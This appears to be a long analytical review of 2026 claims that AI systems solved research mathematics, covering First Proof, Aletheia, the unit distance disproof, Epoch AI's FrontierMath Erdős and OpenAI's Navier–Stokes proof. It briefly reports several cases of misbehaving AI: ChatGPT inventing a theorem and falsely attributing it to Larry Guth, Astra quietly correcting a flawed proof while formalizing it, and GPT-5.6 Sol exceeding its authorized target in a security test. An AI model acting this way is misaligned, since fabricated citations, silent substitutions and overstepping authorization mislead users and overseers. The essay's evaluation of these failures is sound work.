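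OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems at midnight on February 14, a minute after the organizers' deadline, so it can't have copied the official solutions. Pachocki said that the proofs of problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 had a high chance of being correct. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported that mathematicians had already found potential holes in at least one of these six. By February 20, OpenAI had concluded that its proof of problem 2 was wrong, citing the organizers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians.

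OpenAI didn't say what the mistake was. Paul Nelson, who set problem 2, described how ChatGPT 5.2 Pro had failed on it in the organizers' tests. The problem asks for a single function that works for a whole family of cases, but some of ChatGPT's answers used a different function for each case, which is a much easier problem with a well-known solution. Mistakes like this are easy to miss in a long proof. OpenAI's claim of six was based on feedback from experts, and it stood for less than a week after the proofs became public.

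If OpenAI had invited an outsider to repeat the test on February 15, it would have been hard to know what to run, because the model that produced the proofs had changed during the week. The version that solved problem 4 was not the one that had first solved problem 9. Even if OpenAI had saved every version, the outsider would have needed the staff's suggestions, the experts' comments and the people who chose the final drafts. OpenAI later added an appendix of prompts and examples, but said these "aim to simulate" its staff's exchanges with the models, so they are not a full record.

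Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Solvers to Research* that evaluations in research mathematics should cover the whole versioned workflow, including the model's configuration, the resources it used and every human intervention. By that standard, OpenAI's five proofs came from a week's collaboration between several versions of a model and an unknown number of people, so nobody can calculate a single-run success rate from them. The Stack reported that OpenAI's update also included a prompting strategy for producing proofs automatically. That strategy would have been much better to test, but the model was still unreleased.

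### Aletheia's published method

Google's system, Aletheia, was easier to describe. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it runs on Deep Think and searches the web to verify theorems and references as it writes and revises a proof. Feng, Jung and colleagues report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026) that they pasted in the ten problems exactly as the organizers had written them. They then gave Aletheia's answers to Gemini 3 Deep Think with a fixed prompt to act as a journal referee and judge each proof correct, fixable or wrong. Deep Think revised two of the proofs and rejected one attempt at problem 3.

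Feng and colleagues say there was "absolutely no human intervention" in generating the solutions. They asked experts to judge the results, but nobody asked the system follow-up questions, even about steps they didn't understand. They published the prompts and the raw outputs. Google wouldn't let them release the solutions before the official ones came out, so the team emailed their solutions to the organizers 52 minutes before the deadline, and Abouzaid later confirmed this.

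People still played a part in selecting the six successes. Feng and colleagues ran two versions of Aletheia, each on a different base model, and used their own expertise to choose between the answers to each problem. They thought the rules allowed a human expert to pick the best of many attempts, but warned that this gives "a potentially huge performance advantage" that has little to do with what the AI can do. Both versions offered proofs for the same six problems, but one solved only 2, 5, 9 and 10, and the other solved 2, 7, 9, 10 and arguably 8. A mathematician with only one version would therefore have received one or two bad proofs among the six.

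The claim about problem 8 also depends on how complete a proof must be to count as correct. The seven experts found no errors, but most thought that parts of the proof were vague, and two thought it was too vague to count. The weakest part was the step that extends a smoothing from the corners of a surface along its edges. Abouzaid, who set the problem, had found that the public models' attempts went wrong at much the same place, and he said that those errors could be repaired with a lot of calculation. Google chose its own experts, some of them partly affiliated with the company, whereas each problem's author judged the public models' answers. Different standards may therefore account for some of the gap on this problem.

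Because Google published its failures, *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) could test an AI proof checker on Aletheia's two answers to problem 7, one valid and one invalid. The flaw in the invalid proof was so well hidden that the testers cut the text down to the faulty argument and made an unstated assumption explicit before giving it to the checker.

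This is still an output check, since nobody outside Google could run Aletheia. Readers have to rely on Google's statement that no one intervened. Google also reported the amount of computation only as a multiple of what an earlier problem had needed, so outsiders can't convert it into dollars or chip hours. Feng and colleagues noted that their study did not represent all of Google's efforts on First Proof. Other teams at Google may also have tried the problems, and any failures they had would be missing from the attempt count.

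### Why the companies did better

The headline comparison of eight problems solved by internal systems with two solved by public models exaggerates the gap. The eight combine two companies' best answers after a week's work, while the two come from prompts with no follow-up. People using public models solved three with a week's work. A fairer comparison is between those three and OpenAI's five, or the four or five that each version of Aletheia solved. That is still a clear difference, and it has several possible causes.

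OpenAI may have had a better model. Its early version solved the same two problems as the public models, and later versions solved more, as expected if training was making the model stronger. But the staff were also learning which strategies looked promising and passing them to the model as hints. Outsiders can't separate the effect of training from that of the hints without a run of the final version on its own.

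A better model probably explains less of Google's result. One version of Aletheia, which solved four problems, used the same base model as the Deep Think upgrade that Google released to subscribers on February 12, a day before the deadline. Subscribers had that model but not the agent built around it. The organizers had run their tests a week before the upgrade.

That leaves the harness and the compute, which are hard to separate because a harness that keeps checking and revising uses more compute. On problem 7, Aletheia used about ten times as much compute as Google had seen it use on any earlier problem. A 2023 book had listed problem 7 as open, so it was harder than a typical lemma. Problem 10 needed much less compute. Two of Google's researchers solved it with the public version of Deep Think by sampling several answers and combining the best parts, though that isn't autonomous either.

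If Google's account is true, human help can't explain Aletheia's score. Google's result also makes OpenAI's more believable, because it suggests that an AI system could solve this many of the problems without being given ideas. Most likely, Google owed its lead mainly to its harness and compute, and OpenAI owed its lead to a stronger model with some help from its staff. To measure how much each factor contributed, someone would have to run the systems and change one factor at a time.

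### The second batch: public models only

The organizers wanted a second round to distinguish between these possibilities. When they announced it in March, they seemed willing to include internal models under supervision. "If it is not a public model, then we need to run it," Abouzaid told Scientific American, "because otherwise, it's not clear what we're testing."

The organizers eventually adopted a stricter rule, accepting only systems built on models that any member of the public could use by May 28, 2026 (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). They turned down offers to test the most advanced internal models, according to *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* (Moskowitz). *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the rule excluded Aletheia and the full, unreleased version of Anthropic's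 Claude Mythos. OpenAI was the only large company to take part, with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Three academic teams entered harnesses built on public models.

The organizers ran every system themselves on rented cloud machines. Each system received the ten problems in one file and had 24 hours to return its proofs, with no further contact. Thirty experts graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. Two or three referees read each proof and rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. To decide between minor and major revisions, they asked whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the error without their checking the correction. The organizers published the problems, proofs, referee reports, logs and code.

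ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, did best, with six proofs that the editors passed as flawless or needing only minor revisions. The editors also passed five by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, five by a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and one by a Princeton harness that had technical trouble. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave ranges of six to seven for ProofCouncil and four to five for ChatGPT because some proofs were borderline. ProofCouncil might have gained a seventh if errors in OpenAI's API hadn't stopped it from answering problem 6, which ChatGPT solved on its own.

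This round also measured the effect of using a harness. ProofCouncil, a harness that relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and consulted Claude and other models, solved two problems that ChatGPT alone did not. One was to prove that a system governed by an equation with random noise can settle into at most one long-run pattern. ChatGPT misquoted a known theorem at the crucial point. ProofCouncil found a correct proof that differed from the human one and impressed the referees.

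ProofCouncil's better result cost $3,186, including $951 for a failed attempt at problem 4, compared with $117 for ChatGPT's run. Spending alone wasn't enough, since the UCLA harness cost $4,799 and its answers passed on no more problems than ChatGPT's did. Still, these figures make it more plausible that a company with a good harness and a large budget could have gotten well ahead of public users in February.

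The referee reports also show why correct-looking proofs need expert readers. On problem 4, ChatGPT invented a theorem almost identical to the statement it was supposed to prove, and falsely attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. It then deduced the answer from that theorem in a few steps.

### The third batch

In October 2026 the organizers repeated the exercise with five systems, again using only public models. They now allowed problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. Referees scored correctness separately from writing and attribution. A wrong proof could earn a negative score, while declining to answer earned zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scale as −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct.

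First Proof (2026) reported on October 14 that GPT-6 Astra had solved seven of the ten problems for $36 and that ProofCouncil had solved nine for $1,888. Each problem was solved by at least one system. MerLean, another academic harness, solved four. Anthropic's Siege, built on Claude Opus 5.5, solved three and declined to answer five. Humanize, which ran on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none in a run that cost about $2,000.

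First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) shows that ProofCouncil could call GPT-6 Astra, Astra Pro, and models from Anthropic and Google, so the way it organized the work can't fully explain the two extra problems it solved. MerLean also used Astra but solved three fewer problems than Astra did alone, so a harness can make a model perform worse.

### Why the batches don't add up to a trend

It is tempting to read the three rounds as a single series in which OpenAI's public models went from two problems to five to seven. By that reading, the public had caught up with OpenAI's internal model by June. The rounds differ too much for this:

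| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Participants | Organizers | Organizers |
| Time allowed | About a week | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Grading | Informal discussion | Blind referees, four grades | Blind referees, scores from −1 to 1 |
| Public models without a harness | 2 (ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think) | 5 (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro) | 7 (GPT-6 Astra) |
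| ProofCouncil | Not entered | 6 | 9 |
| Internal models | 5 (OpenAI) and 6 (Google) | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The organizers also chose the second batch of problems differently. They first tried each candidate on several public models, including ChatGPT 5.5 at its high settings but not the Pro version. Those models solved none of the ten problems in the final set, whereas the February set included two that public models could solve. If the June problems were harder for AI as a result, a rise from two to five understates how much the models improved.

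Ten problems is also a very small sample. A system with a 60% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, would score from four to eight about 90% of the time, so a move from five to seven could be luck. First Proof says that frontier systems improved between June and October, and they probably did, but these two scores are weak evidence. The size of ProofCouncil's gain also depends on how its June proofs are counted. First Proof says that ProofCouncil solved two more problems than in June, which implies a June score of seven, but the editors had passed only six proofs. The extra one is presumably problem 6.

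Running today's public models on the February problems wouldn't settle the matter either, because the solutions have been online since then. Comparisons within a batch are much safer because every system faced the same problems and, after February, the same conditions.

### Leaving out the internal models

Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, defended the public-only rule, telling Moskowitz that a project meant to serve mathematicians and the wider public has to test what those people can use. The score of a system that isn't for sale is of little use to a mathematician deciding whether to pay for one. The rule also lets anyone with enough money rerun the published harnesses on other problems, at least until the companies retire the models the harnesses use.

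But the rule also meant the second batch of problems couldn't be used to explain the gap that had helped prompt it. Outsiders still don't know whether OpenAI's February model could have solved five such problems without help from the company's staff, or whether Aletheia would have done as well on problems Google's team had never seen it attempt. Kevin Barreto, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge, told Castelvecchi that he would have liked to see the companies' internal models tested, "just to see where the actual frontier currently is."

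Abouzaid had said that the organizers wanted to be able to tell young people what mathematics would look like in a few years, an aim that supports Barreto's view. Public models are a good guide to what mathematicians can do now, but a model still in training is a better guide to what they will soon be able to buy. The longer companies hold their models back, the more the rule leaves out. GPT-6 Astra entered the October test about a month after its release, so the delay was short in that case. If a company kept its best model private for a year, First Proof's results would lag much further behind what the company's models could do.

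Excluding internal models from the main results was sensible, but the organizers could have tested them separately. A company would supply a fixed version of its model, and the organizers would run it under the same rules as the other models and report its score in a separate table. Epoch AI did something similar for *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), running a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with a set budget and one attempt per problem. Readers couldn't repeat such a test until the model was released, but they would know that someone outside the company had run it and counted the failures.

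## The unit distance conjecture and ten open problems, before GPT-6 Astra was released

The First Proof organizers knew the answers to their problems before any AI tried them. In May and August 2026, OpenAI announced results on problems that had been open for a decade or more, both times from a model that outsiders couldn't run. GPT-6 Astra, the public model linked to the August results, began reaching customers on September 3. Epoch AI tested a pre-release version of it on 68 other open problems and counted the failures, providing an outside measurement to compare with the company's claims.

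### The unit distance problem

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points placed one unit apart in a row give $n - 1$ pairs, and a unit square grid gives about $2n$. Erdős showed that a carefully scaled grid gives about $n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $C$. The extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than $n$. He conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, and eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

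On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of $n$, the model's construction has at least $n^{1+\delta}$ unit-distance pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number, and any such $\delta$ refutes the conjecture. The proof didn't give a value for $\delta$, but the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that it can be about 0.014. At that rate, the average number of unit-distance partners per point doubles only when the number of points grows by a factor of about $2 \times 10^{21}$. Senger (2026) notes in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* that the best upper bound is still $n^{4/3}$, so Erdős's original question remains open.

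*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains the construction. It starts with a lattice, a regular grid of points, in a space made up of $f$ copies of the plane. It then uses shifts that carry the lattice onto itself and move every point by exactly one unit in each of the $f$ planes. Projecting the lattice onto one of those planes puts any two points that differ by such a shift exactly one unit apart. Within a window of fixed size, the number of points grows exponentially with $f$. Algebraic number theory provides lattices in which the number of shifts also grows exponentially, and fast enough to outweigh the losses at the edge of the window. The number of partners per point is therefore at least a fixed power of the number of points, and $\delta$ comes from that power.

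Erdős's grid is the simplest case of this, with a single plane. The natural extension is to choose one richer number system and take more and more of its points. Sawin explains that this gives only Erdős's bound, whichever system you choose, so people who tried it had no sign that changing the system would help. The model instead kept the window fixed and let the dimension grow. Jacob Tsimerman, who had once looked briefly for a counterexample, had thought of doing that too, but he considered it an intimidating approach that often fails.

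### What the outside mathematicians checked

Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that Lijie Chen ran the model at OpenAI and that his colleagues Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. They then asked outside experts to check it. One of them, Daniel Litt, knew the number theory involved and says he was quickly convinced.

Nine mathematicians, including Litt, Sawin and Tsimerman, wrote their own version of the proof, which is shorter and somewhat more general. The model had delicately balanced several primes, and Sawin noticed that one was enough. This simplification is stronger evidence that the proof is correct than a referee's report that finds no gaps, because people who can simplify an argument have usually understood it. Someone later formalized the result in Lean. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026),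 the model's proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

OpenAI had good reason to bring in outsiders, because in October 2025 one of its executives had wrongly posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had found solutions in published papers. *A Discovery by Accident?*, an essay by vzocca, recounts how the mistake was exposed by Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who runs a website cataloging Erdős's problems. Bloom is one of the nine, and he accepts that this time the model produced a new and valid proof.

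The theorem is therefore settled, but outsiders must still mostly take OpenAI's word for the conditions of the run. The company says it built the model for general reasoning, not specifically for mathematics, and gave it no special software for searching through proof strategies. Alon and colleagues say in a footnote that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the exposition using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the published proof isn't the model's raw output. The chain of thought that OpenAI released is also abridged.

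"One shot" means that the model wrote the proof in a single run, not that it made only one attempt, as vzocca points out. Any number of other runs may have failed. OpenAI found the proof while testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, but its announcement doesn't say how large the collection was or how often the model's claimed proofs were wrong. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, warns that without knowing about those failures, it is easy to draw the wrong conclusions about what AI can do.

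Wood also objected that the model's paper did not cite closely related earlier work. Mathematicians assume that a human author who omits such work didn't know of it, but a model has in some sense read nearly everything. Victor Wang thinks the chain of thought probably shows the model drawing on papers by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna, who had built number systems with the required properties for other purposes.

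Most of the proof's ingredients already existed, and the new step was to combine them in ever higher dimensions. This affects both who deserves credit and what the proof shows about the model's abilities. Wood believes that a group with the same expertise as the nine would have found a counterexample in about the time the nine spent on the model's proof, but nobody had a reason to assemble one because most experts thought the conjecture was true. If she is right, the model's advantage was its broad knowledge and sustained work on an unpopular idea. This is valuable, but it may help less with problems that need new theory.

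### How often the model could do it

After verifying the proof, OpenAI ran its models on the problem again with different amounts of test-time compute and published a chart of their success rates. A figure of about 48% has circulated for these repeats, but it appears in neither the text of OpenAI's announcement nor the mathematicians' paper. It may be someone's reading of the chart and is best treated as unconfirmed. The same number appears in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra as the rate at which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorized target in a security test.

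A single success doesn't show how reliable a model is. With a 48% success rate, three independent attempts would produce at least one correct proof about 86% of the time. With a success rate of one in a thousand, it would take nearly 700 attempts to have an even chance of producing one, and an expert might have to read hundreds of convincing but wrong proofs to find it.

Even if the 48% success rate were confirmed, it would apply only to this problem, which OpenAI chose to repeat because a model had already solved it. The success rate across the whole collection could still be very low.

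### Ten results in August

On August 1, OpenAI announced results on ten more problems, which it credited to "an internal version of Astra, our next major model." According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, there had been no progress on the main result for any of the problems for at least a decade. Some of the results are complete answers. For example, the model disproved a conjecture by Alain Connes about when an algebra built from a group determines the group, and settled Eugène Ehrhart's conjecture about the volume of certain convex shapes. Others, such as a new limit on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions, improve a bound without fully answering the question.

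Three of Erdős's problems were also on the list. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom describes two of them and the unit distance problem as famous in their fields and the subject of many papers. He calls the AI solutions a "watershed moment." He had previously criticized the use of Erdős problems as a measure of AI progress, since many are obscure and easy, which makes his opinion of these somewhat more credible.

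OpenAI's staff turned the arguments into manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* reports that the manuscripts run to 249 pages and that the Lean files contain no "sorry," the word that marks an unproven step. The Lean files give outsiders a better starting point than the manuscripts alone, but someone who knows the field still has to compare each formal statement with the original problem. OpenAI put the files online for anyone to check.

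The files don't show how the model found the proofs. OpenAI says that its system generated the mathematical arguments and that people helped only with the manuscripts and the formalization. The only account of the process it released is "a model's narration of its thinking process," which outsiders can't compare with the original record.

OpenAI wrote that the total number of tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Willison (2026) took this to mean up to $2,000 per problem, but the wording suggests a total for all ten, or about $200 each. Channel Insider and Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* also treat it as a total. GPT-6 Astra later cost about twice as much per token as Sol, so a customer paying Astra's prices would have spent nearly $400 per problem. The figure covers finding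 the solutions, and OpenAI describes the manuscripts and Lean proofs as later steps.

OpenAI called the ten results "a selection" and disclosed no failures. Willison also remarked that there was no news of how many other problems the company had spent money on without success. The number of attempts doesn't affect whether the ten proofs are correct, but a mathematician with a favorite open problem should expect much less of Astra if OpenAI tried 1,000 problems than if it tried 12.

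### Which model became GPT-6 Astra

The August results came from some version of the model that OpenAI released as GPT-6 Astra. At the launch, OpenAI said that Astra had already helped solve long-standing open problems, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) credited the results to the model "released this week." But OpenAI hasn't said whether customers got the same version that found the proofs. OpenAI had at least a month to continue training the model, and the o3 release had shown that two different models can share a name. Still, there is less reason for suspicion than there was with o3, because GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems in First Proof's third batch, which the organizers ran themselves after the release.

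The origin of the unit distance proof is less certain. In May, OpenAI described the model that produced it only as a new general-purpose reasoning model. In August, in the post where it named Astra, OpenAI called the May system "an unreleased model" and didn't link it to Astra. The May model may have been an early version of Astra, or a separate experiment that never became a product. OpenAI hasn't published anything that settles the question, so the unit distance proof shouldn't be cited as evidence of what GPT-6 Astra can do.

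OpenAI has sometimes made the connection much easier to follow. It announced a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for more than 50 years, on the day of the full public release of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that found the proof. Readers could try the model that same day. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that the prompt encouraged the model not to give up. Astra's launch post likewise included two new results on prime numbers. One shows that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous record of 240. OpenAI says only that Astra "helped establish" this result.

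A company may also keep a model internal for reasons that have little to do with its mathematical ability. In 2026, for example, OpenAI restricted even internal use of one long-horizon model on safety grounds.

### Epoch AI's count of successes and failures

FrontierMath Erdős was meant to supply what the announcements lacked. Bloom looked for conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal, and chose 68 that were still open in August 2026. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time, and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. It could use mathematical software and an offline library of papers dated up to 2022, but not the internet. A separate program checked that the model had proved exactly the statement it was given and had added no axioms.

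The pre-release Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Astra also produced a third solution, but Epoch AI removed it from the score because it exceeded the cost limit. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices at the time of the run, so Epoch AI had calculated the run's cost using Sol's prices. Astra's actual prices were about twice as high, which brought the cost of the third solution to $405.

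Epoch AI also made many less systematic attempts with the same model, often with bigger budgets. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five conjectures:

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
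| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | – |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is probably the oldest of Erdős's open questions. It concerns sets of $n$ positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum, such as the powers of two from 1 to $2^{n-1}$. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set must always be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$, and Astra proved that it need not be.

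On the five problems it solved at least once, Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts, or 70%. It never solved the other 56 in the table. A repeat rate like the reported 48% for unit distance is therefore quite plausible, but a model can have such a rate and still fail on nearly every other problem. A high repeat rate does show that a success wasn't a fluke. The six disproofs of problem 74 seem to include three different arguments, so the model wasn't just repeating one.

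Epoch AI's successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, including writing the proof in Lean, so OpenAI's $2,000, or about $400 for each of the August results, is believable. But most of Epoch AI's spending went to failed attempts. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 and produced two solutions, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000 and produced five, or about $44,000 per solution. OpenAI may have spent a similar amount or more on attempts it didn't report.

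The test probably understates Astra's ability for two reasons. Bloom chose from problems that were still open in August, after OpenAI had announced its results, so the list left out the hard Erdős problems that AI had already solved. Also, a model that finds a correct argument still fails if it can't finish the Lean proof within its budget. The unit distance proof might well have failed for this reason, given how much code its formalization needed. The 3% score therefore measures how often Astra can solve and formalize a problem from this list for $300, not the success rate behind the August announcement.

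### Running the announced problems again

Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) at Google Research tried the unit distance problem on a public model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Stellar Colosseum*, they ran the model without internet access in a harness that explores many strategies, attacks each one and carries the surviving ideas into the next round. After 15 rounds of exploration, the system produced a 22-page draft that reached the same central construction as OpenAI's model. Lin and colleagues describe the draft as "pursuing" a bound with an explicit exponent, which is more cautious than claiming a checked proof.

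Gemini 3.1 Pro was available before OpenAI's announcement, so it probably hadn't seen the proof in training. But the people who ran it knew that the conjecture was false, which helps a lot. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine who checked the original proof, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. His first hint for this problem is to look for a counterexample, which he says had never occurred to him. Anyone who repeats the experiment can give that hint away by how they word the question. They also know what a good answer looks like, so they can tell when a run is worth continuing.

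Rerunning the problems on the released Astra has the same weakness as testing it on old Olympiad problems, because the unit distance proof has been online since May and the other ten since August. OpenAI could also have trained Astra on its own models' solutions before publishing them. A success would therefore be weak evidence that the released version could have found the proofs itself. Repeated failures would be more informative, because they would suggest that customers had received a weaker model or less computation than OpenAI's researchers had used.

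The same thing will gradually happen to FrontierMath Erdős as people publish solutions. Epoch AI says that for later models, it can leave out any problem solved before a model's training data ended and compare all models on the rest.

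## Navier–Stokes and the mass release of proofs from one internal model

On September 8, 2026, five days after GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers, OpenAI announced that a newer internal model had solved an open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution. Four weeks after the announcement, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model, and this time the company said roughly how many problems the model had tried.

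### A smooth force and an unbounded speed

The equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid that can't be compressed:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u \cdot \nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu \Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla \cdot u = 0$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity at each point, $p$ is its pressure, $\nu$ is its viscosity, and $f$ is any external force, such as stirring. The prize problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. The alternative is a singularity, or "blowup," in which the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Viscosity works against this by evening out differences in speed.

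OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims that blowup can happen. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) gives the exact theorem. For every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force, acting only in a bounded region and for a limited time, that sets a resting fluid in motion. The flow stays smooth until time $t = 1$, but its maximum speed grows without bound as $t$ approaches 1. Its total energy stays finite because the fast-moving region shrinks as it speeds up.

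The problem is still hard when a force is allowed. It is easy to write down a flow that blows up and then solve the first equation for the force $f$, but $f$ will usually blow up too, which amounts to pushing the fluid infinitely hard. The model had to find a flow in which the other terms of the equation grow without limit yet cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth. Its solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin thread. At the vortex's midplane, the core's width shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{1-t}$.

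The Clay Institute's official formulation contains four statements, labeled A to D, and proving any one of them resolves the problem. Under A and B, flows with no outside force always stay smooth, while under C and D, a flow driven by a smooth force can break down. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D, which cover a fluid filling all of space and one that repeats periodically. Nobody yet knows whether a flow can break down with no outside force. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) proposes criteria for a computer search for such a flow.

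### How OpenAI ran the agents

OpenAI says it began training the model on August 28. On September 1, its staff heard a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they decided to try the model on all the open ones and a few other important questions. They launched groups of agents, which were copies of the model that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages to others in their group. Some groups got statements A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem, and others got C and D.

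The staff also set some easier problems, including the blowup question for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours by finding a flow that blows up with no outside force. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. They used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the other groups. When further training produced a better version of the model, they switched the agents to it.

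The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it.

The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens, more than 50 times as many as Nvidia's system used on all six problems of the 2026 Olympiad. OpenAI used about 300 billion across every problem it tried, which Willison calculated would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million at the same prices. That estimate excludes the text the agents read, which may have been considerable because they sent one another 2.7 million messages. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars," according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Noam Brown, who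 had worked on the 2025 Olympiad model, called it a "very expensive process" in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

### What the Lean proof settles

OpenAI published a 166-page manuscript on Navier–Stokes, a 57-page one on Euler, and Lean files for both. According to *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations in Lean* (2026), the files cover forced breakdown in both of the Clay Institute's settings and the unforced Euler result. If the formal statements match the problems, the theorems are true. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in the result, and Scientific American wrote that it "all but guarantees its correctness."

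The Lean check is much weaker evidence for the 166-page manuscript. A program that translates a proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, even if the program changed the argument. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrated this by giving GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof of a true claim, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$. The proof factored the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Asked to write that argument in Lean, Astra returned a valid proof with the correct factors. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the file could easily have believed that the original proof was right.

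Bastounis and colleagues found differences between OpenAI's manuscript and its Lean files. One lemma in the manuscript bounds the first $m$ derivatives of a function using $m+4$ derivatives of another function. The closest Lean version needs $m+5$, so it proves something weaker. The manuscript and the Lean files also differ in the formula for a bound on a pressure term and in the argument for it.

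These differences don't cast doubt on the theorem, because the Lean proof uses its own estimates. They matter to a mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma from the manuscript, since Lean may never have checked that lemma. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the manuscript contains an error. They advise giving the manuscript the same peer review as any other paper.

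That review was apparently still unfinished in December 2026. The proof had not been verified by referees as of September 12, according to *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that the Clay Institute had not accepted it, and neither the institute nor a journal seems to have announced its acceptance since. Experts often need months or years to review a major result, so the delay isn't a sign of trouble. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

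Other mathematicians have begun to work with the proof. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) appeared in September and cites specific sections and appendices of OpenAI's manuscript. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) followed in November. The first part constructs a flow that keeps its shape as it shrinks, and the second uses rapidly oscillating pulses to correct the remaining error.

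### Whether the proof was independent

The rumor that prompted OpenAI's effort concerned two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had proved that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force, but had not solved Navier–Stokes. According to *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), Lean files verify that proof too. Willison recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that the two had worked on the problem for almost a year, using both Claude and Codex heavily, before a breakthrough on August 15.

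Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had tackled the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method on a related one. OpenAI denied the allegations. Credit is mostly a matter for the people involved, but the dispute also affects what the proof shows about the model. If the key idea came from Buckmaster and Alpöge, the model did less of the work than OpenAI's account suggests.

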